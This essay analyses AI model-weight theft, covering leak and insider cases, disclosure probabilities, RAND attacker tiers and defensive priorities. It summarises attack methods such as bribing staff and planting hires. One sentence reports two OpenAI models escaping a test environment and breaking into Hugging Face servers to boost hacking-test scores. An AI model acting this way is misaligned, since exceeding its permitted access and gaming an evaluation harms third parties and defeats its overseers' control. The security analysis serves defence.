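In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and AI-drawn pictures. NovelAI confirmed the break-in. Files then appeared on the forum 4chan, including source code and the weights of an image model the company had launched days earlier. Hobbyists ran the model on their own computers and blended its weights into other free models. Because an outsider stole these weights, the finding that no weight theft has been confirmed is defensible only for frontier models.

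The next two leaks didn't require a break-in. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. Programmers soon ran the smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested the uploader credit Mistral.

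In all three cases, someone gave the weights away, and no sale is known. Banerjee doubted that activists had the skill to steal weights, but people who already have a copy don't need that skill. These cases are a biased sample, though, because publishing the weights exposed the leaks. A quiet sale to a government in the same years would probably not be on the list.

The leaked models also needed less hardware to run than a frontier model leaked today would. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each. Kimi K3's file is 12 times that size. A leaked frontier model would be useful to companies that can rent a large server, but few hobbyists could run it at home.

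On the Hugging Face page for *numbat*, the anonymous uploader burner22 claims to have taken an unfinished model from an Anthropic training run. If true, this would change what the public record shows. The page lists only one of the model's 772 weight files, or 0.13 percent, which is far too little to run. The stated size of 7.72 TB for about 14 trillion parameters is plausible, but anyone could calculate such a figure and fill a file with random numbers.

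The uploader also says that the model's codename appears in source code Anthropic accidentally released in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this release contained around 500,000 lines of code from the Claude Code assistant but no model weights. Outsiders could read that code, so knowing the codename does not prove that the file is genuine. Anthropic could check by comparing the file with its own weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed a match.

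### Know-how and the people who took it

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker appeared to be an individual without government ties. No motive or use of the information has become public.

The public record contains much more about Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the material covered the hardware, including chip designs, and software that Google's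 data centres use to train large models. It would have helped someone build an AI data centre, but it didn't include a model.

Ding wanted to go into business. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

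The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding received a sentence of one year minus one day, according to Miller (2026), and is appealing his conviction.

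In October, the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on a Chinese investment firm and its funds. The sanctions stop Americans from investing in them, which is much milder than cutting off their supply of chips. The case helps check R, the harm from the response. The penalties were serious for Ding, but even with the thief identified and in custody, they were modest compared with what a government might gain from such secrets.

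Two newer insider cases rest on allegations. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he was due to join OpenAI. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that prosecutors have not alleged a motive or said that a foreign government directed him, and that the law presumes him innocent. OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data.

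| Case | What was taken | Apparent motive | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and source code | Unknown | Published; hobbyists ran it |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Sharing the model | Published; hobbyists ran it |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | Enthusiasm, according to Mensch | Published; hobbyists ran it |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Know-how | Unknown | None |
| Ding, 2022–23 | Know-how | A start-up | Pitches to investors |
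| xAI engineer, 2025 (alleged) | Know-how | A job at a rival | None |
| OpenAI recording, 2026 (alleged) | Unknown | None alleged | None |

Three of the seven cases involved weights, and three involved know-how. Money was an apparent motive only in the Ding and xAI cases, where the expected reward was a business or a job. Nobody in the table is known to have sold anything, whereas North Korea's hackers stole coins to spend them.

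TechCentral.ie reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, looking for information that would raise their scores on a hacking test.

### Why no frontier theft is on the list

Perhaps few thieves have tried to steal a frontier model. The attacker who tampered with LiteLLM in October 2026 tested stolen logins for access to AI models, and such access is easier to resell than weights. Ding took plans for infrastructure, but he may never have been able to reach the weights of Google's models, so his choice is weak evidence that he didn't want them. Records of other break-ins would be more useful. If they showed that intruders could repeatedly have taken a frontier model's weights and didn't, the intruders probably didn't want them. A hacking unit's written orders would be better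 evidence still, but they seldom become public.

Others may have tried and failed. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Failure therefore explains the lack of criminal thefts better than the lack of thefts by leading states. Developers could help settle this by publishing how many attempts they had blocked and how far those attempts got. They could also hire testers to imitate an OC4 operation. If the testers usually reached the weights, good security could not be the main reason for the lack of recorded thefts.

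The evidence that a theft could go unnoticed is better. According to Ding's indictment, Google searched his past network activity in late December 2023, after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own company. He had begun copying 19 months earlier. Google told the FBI within days, The Wire China reports, and agents raided his home on January 6, 2024. A thief who didn't need investors would not have promoted himself at such an event.

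The outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 still had access when journalists reported it, according to Fortune (2026). In November, someone replaced a DeepSeek model that Prime Intellect was running for customers with a version that rarely refused requests. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the replacement scored the same on tests of ability. Copying the model would have been harder to notice than replacing it.

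Developers that have kept their records could look for old thefts by searching them for large transfers. Other evidence may take decades to appear. American codebreakers uncovered much of the Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project only in the late 1940s, by reading wartime cables, and the government kept those cables secret until 1995.

That example also fits the last explanation, that someone knows of a theft and has kept quiet. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum intrusion in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government behind him. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, about 15 months later. A theft of weights would be far more embarrassing, but harder to hide, since more people would have to deal with it.

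Governments sometimes make public accusations, as American agencies did when they accused Chinese companies of distillation. But the AI companies could detect distillation in their own customer records, while the evidence for an accusation of weight theft might come from a spy or an intercepted message that the accusation would expose. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should report a theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days. If the office published even a yearly count of these reports, outsiders could tell whether victims were keeping thefts from the public, but not whether other thefts had gone undetected.

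### The arithmetic of an empty record

Suppose that thefts of frontier weights occur independently at an average rate of r a year, and that each has a chance d of becoming public. Public thefts then occur at a rate of rd a year, so the expected number over T years is rdT. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of seeing none:

P(empty record) = exp(−rdT)

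The table covers three years, roughly the period since frontier language models became valuable enough for a state to want.

| Thefts per year (r) | Empty record if d = 0.2 | Empty record if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 | 55% | 7% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5% | Under 0.001% |

If one theft in five becomes public and thieves steal a frontier model every other year, there is a 74 percent chance of seeing no thefts in the public record. With five thefts a year and the same disclosure rate, that chance falls to 5 percent. If nine in ten thefts became public, even one theft a year would almost certainly have appeared in the record by now.

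A lack of public thefts is stronger evidence of weak motive when d is higher. Someone might start out thinking that motive is equally likely to be weak, with 0.1 thefts a year, or strong, with one a year. After three years without a public theft, that person's confidence in weak motive should rise from 50 to 92 percent if d is 0.9, but only to 63 percent if d is 0.2.

Delayed disclosure weakens the evidence further. If every theft that becomes public does so after 18 months, only thefts from the first half of the three years could have appeared yet. At 0.5 thefts a year, the chance of an empty record then rises from 74 to 86 percent for d = 0.2, and from 26 to 51 percent for d = 0.9.

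Even perfect detection of successful thefts would leave the question of motive open, because few thefts could mean either few attempts or many failures.

Cryptocurrency thefts are different because nearly all of them become public. The monitoring team counted about 23 North Korean heists a year. At that rate, if 95 percent of thefts become public, the chance of seeing none in three months is about 0.4 percent, so even three months without a publicly known theft would suggest that the hackers had slowed down or were failing.

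The lack of public cases over three years can rule out weight thefts at the pace of the cryptocurrency thefts, 23 a year. If each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public case in that time would be about one in a million. But there are far more cryptocurrency companies to rob than frontier developers. Suppose there are 200 worthwhile cryptocurrency targets and five frontier developers. If hackers robbed each developer as often as each cryptocurrency company, they would steal a frontier model about 0.6 times a year, and there would still be a 71 percent chance of no public case in three years.

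## Do the differences make weight theft rarer, or change who attempts it?

Model weights are harder to sell than cryptocurrency and cost more to use, and stealing them may provoke a harsher response. These differences may make weight theft rarer by removing most attackers' reason to try. Alternatively, they may deter only attackers who would probably have failed, leaving states that can run a stolen model in secret and bear the consequences. Both can be partly right, since the number of attempts can fall much further than the number of successful thefts.

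### The case for rarer thefts

Most criminal hackers want money, and stealing model weights is a poor way to get it. Stolen weights have no market price, few buyers could run them, and free models already do most of what a criminal needs. A team that spends months breaking into an AI company also gives up the cryptocurrency it could have stolen in that time.

Having fewer of these attackers lowers the risk of theft even if each one is unlikely to succeed. If 100 groups each have an independent 1 percent chance of stealing a model in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

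Attackers who don't try to steal weights don't get better at it. North Korea's early hacking was technically unimpressive, but its hackers have since practised on 100 cryptocurrency thefts, and a network of brokers has grown up to launder the proceeds. Nothing similar exists for weights, so a weak motive today may keep the chance of success low for years.

The argument also applies to states. A strategic state can get much of the benefit of stolen weights from free models or distillation, and it has other uses for its best hackers. If a developer discovers the theft and tightens its security, the state may lose access it wanted to keep for stealing a better model.

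### The case for different thieves

A strategic state avoids most of these obstacles. It wants to use the model itself, so it doesn't need a buyer. It can easily afford the one server that a team of analysts needs, and other governments have seldom punished espionage heavily. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that China could use unreleased American models for hacking, military work and AI research.

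Breaking in is also easier for a state. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said Chinese rules require researchers to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A criminal group would have to find or buy such flaws.

On this view, the attackers who drop out are mostly those least likely to succeed, so their absence prevents few thefts, though it may prevent some of the worst outcomes. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, argues that leading states also don't want terrorists to have dangerous AI, so reducing the number of groups able to steal a model is "robustly good" even if those states can still steal one. An intelligence service would probably guard its copy, whereas an activist might publish it. But the service may also be able to do more harm with the model than anyone who dropped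 out.

### What each tier can do

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* bears on the claim that states would succeed where criminals fail. It lists 38 methods an attacker could use to get closer to the weights. Its researchers used interviews with 32 experts to rate how likely a single operation in each tier is to succeed with each method. The table gives four of these ratings and counts the methods rated as having a more than 60 percent chance of working.

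| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Using a large stock of undisclosed software flaws | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
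| Methods with a chance above 60%, out of 38 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Criminal syndicates, which are in OC3, are rated as more capable than the argument that weight theft attracts different thieves suggests. But the ratings apply to an average technology company with basic security. They also cover only one step, and a thief usually needs several to reach and copy the weights.

Small differences in the chance of success at each step compound. If a theft takes four steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, the theft succeeds about 6 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, it succeeds 24 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, 66 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each, so it underestimates the chances of a patient attacker who can try another method.

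The leading AI companies have better than basic security, but probably not enough to stop a state. RAND defines five security levels to match its five tiers of attacker, so a company at level 3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of December 4, in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below it. Both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

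Level 3 should stop criminals and dishonest employees, so being just below it rather than at it matters against them. It matters little against a state, which should be able to defeat either.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expected the leading American companies to reach about this level in 2026. *Security Forecast* accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. An anonymous poll at AI security workshops found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees may be unusually worried about theft, but they also know more than most people about how companies protect their weights.

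Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the most capable attackers are to succeed. Nevo said in the interview that analysts see tens of thousands of low-level attacks a year, but far fewer operations by leading states. Some of the experts he consulted thought ordinary good practice would stop any state, while others thought nothing could. Nevo rejected both extremes, because states have broken into companies that followed good practice but have also failed to get some secrets they wanted.

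### Six kinds of thief

The result of the expected-gain formula, p(V − U) − A − qR, varies between thieves because a different term decides each case. The tiers below are approximate because RAND classifies operations rather than organisations.

| Thief | RAND tier | Deciding term | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | OC2 or OC3 | V: it has no ready buyer, and free models meet most of its needs | Steal something else |
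| Revenue-seeking state | OC4 | A: its hackers could be robbing an exchange | Try occasionally, perhaps to barter |
| Strategic state | OC4 or OC5 | qR: it must avoid discovery or accept the response | Try if the model is valuable enough |
| Rival company | OC3 | R: it could lose customers, suppliers and its freedom to trade | Distil the model instead |
| Insider | OC3 | qR: there are few suspects, and the penalty is prison | Seldom act alone |
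| Ideologue | OC1 to OC3 | p: most lack the skill or access | Publish weights that are easy to take |

Distillation makes weight theft much less attractive to rival companies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described it as the core of six Chinese companies' AI development, and reported that it considerably shortens development and lowers the cost of training (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). A company that can get these benefits by querying a model has little reason to risk a break-in, unless the model it wants isn't available to customers.

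An insider may have an excellent chance of copying the weights but no use for them. A foreign state can solve that problem by recruiting the insider. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of the American staff with access to important AI secrets were already working for the other side in 2024, roughly the proportion of spies in the Manhattan Project. An estimate should count a recruited insider's attempt as the state's, so that the same attempt isn't counted twice.

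The difficulty of selling weights doesn't deter ideologues, who want to give them away. Their obstacle is getting a copy. Nevo noted that Meta gave LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. The LLaMA leak therefore shows what an enthusiast may do with a poorly guarded model, but it is weak evidence about well-guarded ones.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest value at which an attempt is worthwhile:

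V = U + (A + qR) / p

The table applies this to the three thieves who matter most in the comparison, using invented figures in millions of dollars. For the revenue-seeking state, A is the $42 million that one of its best teams could expect from a large cryptocurrency theft. The team would pay for the attack whichever target it chose.

| Thief | p | U | A | qR | Lowest worthwhile V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
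| Criminal group | 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 151 |
| Revenue-seeking state | 10% | 2 | 42 | 0 | 422 |
| Strategic state, mild response | 30% | 3.5 | 10 | 3 | 47 |
| Strategic state, harsh response | 30% | 3.5 | 10 | 20 | 104 |

The criminal group would need to value the weights at $151 million, well above the $100 million that Banerjee guesses a state might pay. North Korea's best team would need an even higher price because its time is so valuable. A less productive team with an attack cost of $10 million would need only $102 million.

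The cost of using stolen weights does little to deter a weak attacker, because a thief pays it only after a successful theft. The cost of the attack comes first and is usually wasted. Making the server free would lower the criminal group's threshold by only $0.5 million, but raising its chance of success from 1 to 5 percent would lower the threshold to about $31 million.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. If weights were as easy to sell as cryptocurrency, twenty criminal groups would each try to steal a frontier model once a year, with a 1 percent chance of success. One revenue-seeking state would try three times a year, with a 10 percent chance each time, and two strategic states would each try once a year, with a 30 percent chance. Real weights are harder to sell, so the criminals and the revenue-seeking state would try a tenth as often, while the strategic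 states would try just as often.

| Thief | Chance of success | Attempts, liquid weights | Thefts, liquid weights | Attempts, real weights | Thefts, real weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Revenue-seeking state | 10% | 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Strategic states | 30% | 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 25 | 1.10 | 4.3 | 0.65 |

Attempts fall by 83 percent, but thefts fall by only 41 percent, because the average attempt's chance of success rises from 4.4 to 15 percent. The strategic states' share of thefts rises from 55 to 92 percent.

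The differences therefore make weight theft rarer, but the thieves who remain are more capable. A company that counted only attempts would greatly overestimate how much safer it had become.

The result depends mainly on how often the strategic states try. If they made one attempt a year instead of two, thefts would fall to 0.35 a year, 68 percent below the figure for liquid weights. That would prevent 0.30 thefts a year, as many as removing 30 criminal attempts would. If the strategic states stopped altogether, 0.05 thefts a year would remain, or one every 20 years.

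Their chance of success matters as much as their number of attempts, and experts disagree widely about that chance. In the next table, only the chance of success changes.

| Strategic states' chance of success | Thefts, liquid weights | Thefts, real weights | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 30% | 1.10 | 0.65 | 41% |
| 60% | 1.70 | 1.25 | 26% |

The differences between coins and weights make theft much rarer if security stops nearly all state attempts, but they mainly change who the thieves are if states usually succeed. The reduction is also larger if criminals have a better chance of success, because more of the abandoned attempts would have worked. If that chance were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the differences would cut thefts from 1.90 to 0.73 a year, or by 62 percent.

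The evidence that strategic states would hold back is weak. The threat of a harsh response gives them a strong reason to hide a stolen model, but may not stop them from stealing it. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, which would make hiding easier. But a state with other ways to get a similar model may decide that theft isn't worth even a small risk.

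The strategic states could easily make two attempts a year. According to RAND, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. If the two states made five attempts a year between them, at the same 30 percent chance of success, they alone would steal an average of 1.5 models a year.

The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence about which version of the example is closest to the truth. If one theft in five becomes public, the chance that none becomes public in three years is 52 percent at 1.10 thefts a year, 68 percent at 0.65 and 81 percent at 0.35.

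### Adjusting an estimate from cryptocurrency thefts

An estimate of weight theft based on cryptocurrency thefts needs separate adjustments for how often hackers try and how often they succeed. If hackers robbed each frontier developer as often as North Korea robs each cryptocurrency company, they would steal about 0.6 models a year, based on the earlier guesses about the number of targets.

If North Korea tries to steal weights a tenth as often as it tries to steal coins, the estimate falls to 0.06. If each attempt is also half as likely to succeed, perhaps because the thief has to move a large file, it falls to 0.03. This covers only North Korea. Strategic states such as China need a separate estimate, because the record of cryptocurrency thefts doesn't show how often they would try to steal a model for their own use. Adding the worked example's figure of 0.60 for those states brings the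 total to 0.63.

The total is close to the unadjusted 0.6, but only by coincidence. The unadjusted figure is based on the wrong attackers, so better security at cryptocurrency exchanges would lower it without making weights any safer, and a crisis between the United States and China would leave it unchanged. Adjusting only for North Korea's weak motive would be a worse mistake, because it would give an estimate of one theft every 17 years.

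A better starting point for strategic states is their record of spying on technology companies, defence contractors and other well-protected targets. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based only on public cases would be too low.

Even known cases are hard to turn into a success rate. In the SolarWinds operation, as Nevo described it in the interview, Russian spies put a backdoor in the systems of 18,000 organisations, then chose more than 200 for further attack and directed each intrusion by hand. Counting this as one attempt, more than 200, or 18,000 would give very different success rates. For AI companies, the most useful unit to count is probably a serious effort to reach one developer's weights.

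### What to defend against

Having fewer attackers would not justify planning for weaker ones. Suppose a developer can either stop every criminal attempt or halve the strategic states' chance of success from 30 to 15 percent. If weights were easy to turn into cash, the first option would prevent 0.20 thefts a year and the second 0.30, so the choice would depend largely on cost. Real weights are harder to sell, so the first option would prevent only 0.02 thefts a year, while the second would still prevent 0.30.

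Basic security is still worth paying for. Criminals have only a 1 percent chance of success in the example because developers already keep most of them out. If lax security raised that chance to 20 percent, even two criminal attempts a year would produce 0.4 thefts a year on average, and more criminals would probably try.

Stopping a state is much harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built data centres that would run models at level 5, the level meant to resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. Some of the data centres' connections would let data through in only one direction. They would also have fixed software and limited links to the outside world, which would be awkward for a company that updates its models often and serves millions of customers.

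Estimates of how long this would take vary. In Dean's scenario, a company goes from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months, with top-priority help from the government and very capable AI. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimated in 2025 that frontier companies were at least several years away from even a minimal version of level 5. The post also warns that strict security would slow research, because fewer people could use the latest models and many experiments would need approval.

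A company that can't protect everything to this standard could start with its unreleased models, which are worth most to a strategic state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a stronger standard, security that can stop at least an OC4 operation, for internal models that pose risks beyond those of the best public model. The expense and inconvenience would then be concentrated on models for which the thief has no good substitute. Once the company releases a model, customers can use or distil it, and the case for such strict protection weakens unless the model is especially dangerous.

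### What could reverse the result

The worked example describes conditions in late 2026, but several changes could attract the attackers who are now absent or make the remaining ones try harder. The table applies invented changes to the figures for real weights.

| Change | New assumptions | Attempts a year | Thefts a year | Strategic states' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As in the worked example | 4.3 | 0.65 | 92% |
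| Cheaper inference | Criminals and the revenue-seeking state try twice as often | 6.6 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Better AI agents | Criminals try 10 times at 10%; the revenue-seeking state tries once at 20% | 13 | 1.80 | 33% |
| Wider gap to open-weight models | Criminals try 10 times, the revenue-seeking state 3 times and the strategic states 4 times | 17 | 1.60 | 75% |
| Crisis between states | Strategic states try 6 times at 50% | 8.3 | 3.05 | 98% |

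Cheaper inference has the smallest effect because a server for one team is already affordable. It would matter more to a thief who wanted to run a public service or give the model to a whole economy. The Cipher Brief suggests that a Chinese company could also cut the cost by using a stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. These would be less capable than the original, but the thief could use them widely despite export controls. Cheaper inference would also make free models cheaper to run, so it would not by itself make stolen weights more attractive.

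AI agents could change who is likely to steal weights by supplying skills that criminals lack. They could also make a theft more likely to succeed and reduce the labour it requires. IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for attacks that use AI (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026).

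Banerjee thinks weak attackers could steal weights only if AI helped attackers far more than defenders. Even then, Banerjee would worry more about states. In the table's example, however, criminals would commit 1.0 of the 1.8 thefts a year. But defenders can use agents to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so criminals' chance of success may not rise as far as it does in the example. A criminal with an agent capable of robbing a frontier developer might also have little use for the developer's model, except to sell it.

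A wider gap between closed and open-weight models would make stolen weights more valuable to everyone. An advantage that begins at $10 million a month and shrinks evenly to zero would be worth $120 million over a two-year gap, compared with $35 million over seven months. Thieves would also have time to find a buyer, because with a two-year gap the model would still be worth $67.5 million after a six-month delay.

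Measures that protect American companies could widen this gap. Stronger defences against distillation and tighter limits on Chinese companies' access to chips may slow the developers that publish the best free models, and would also leave those companies with fewer alternatives to theft.

A crisis between the United States and China could have the largest effect. If the two countries had broken off trade and imposed heavy sanctions, China would have less to lose from being accused of theft. It might also want the model more urgently and assign an OC5 operation to get it. Fear of war could instead make China more cautious, especially if the United States threatened to treat the theft of a frontier model as an attack. It might also lead governments to protect the leading companies as they protect weapons laboratories, which would make each attempt less likely to succeed.
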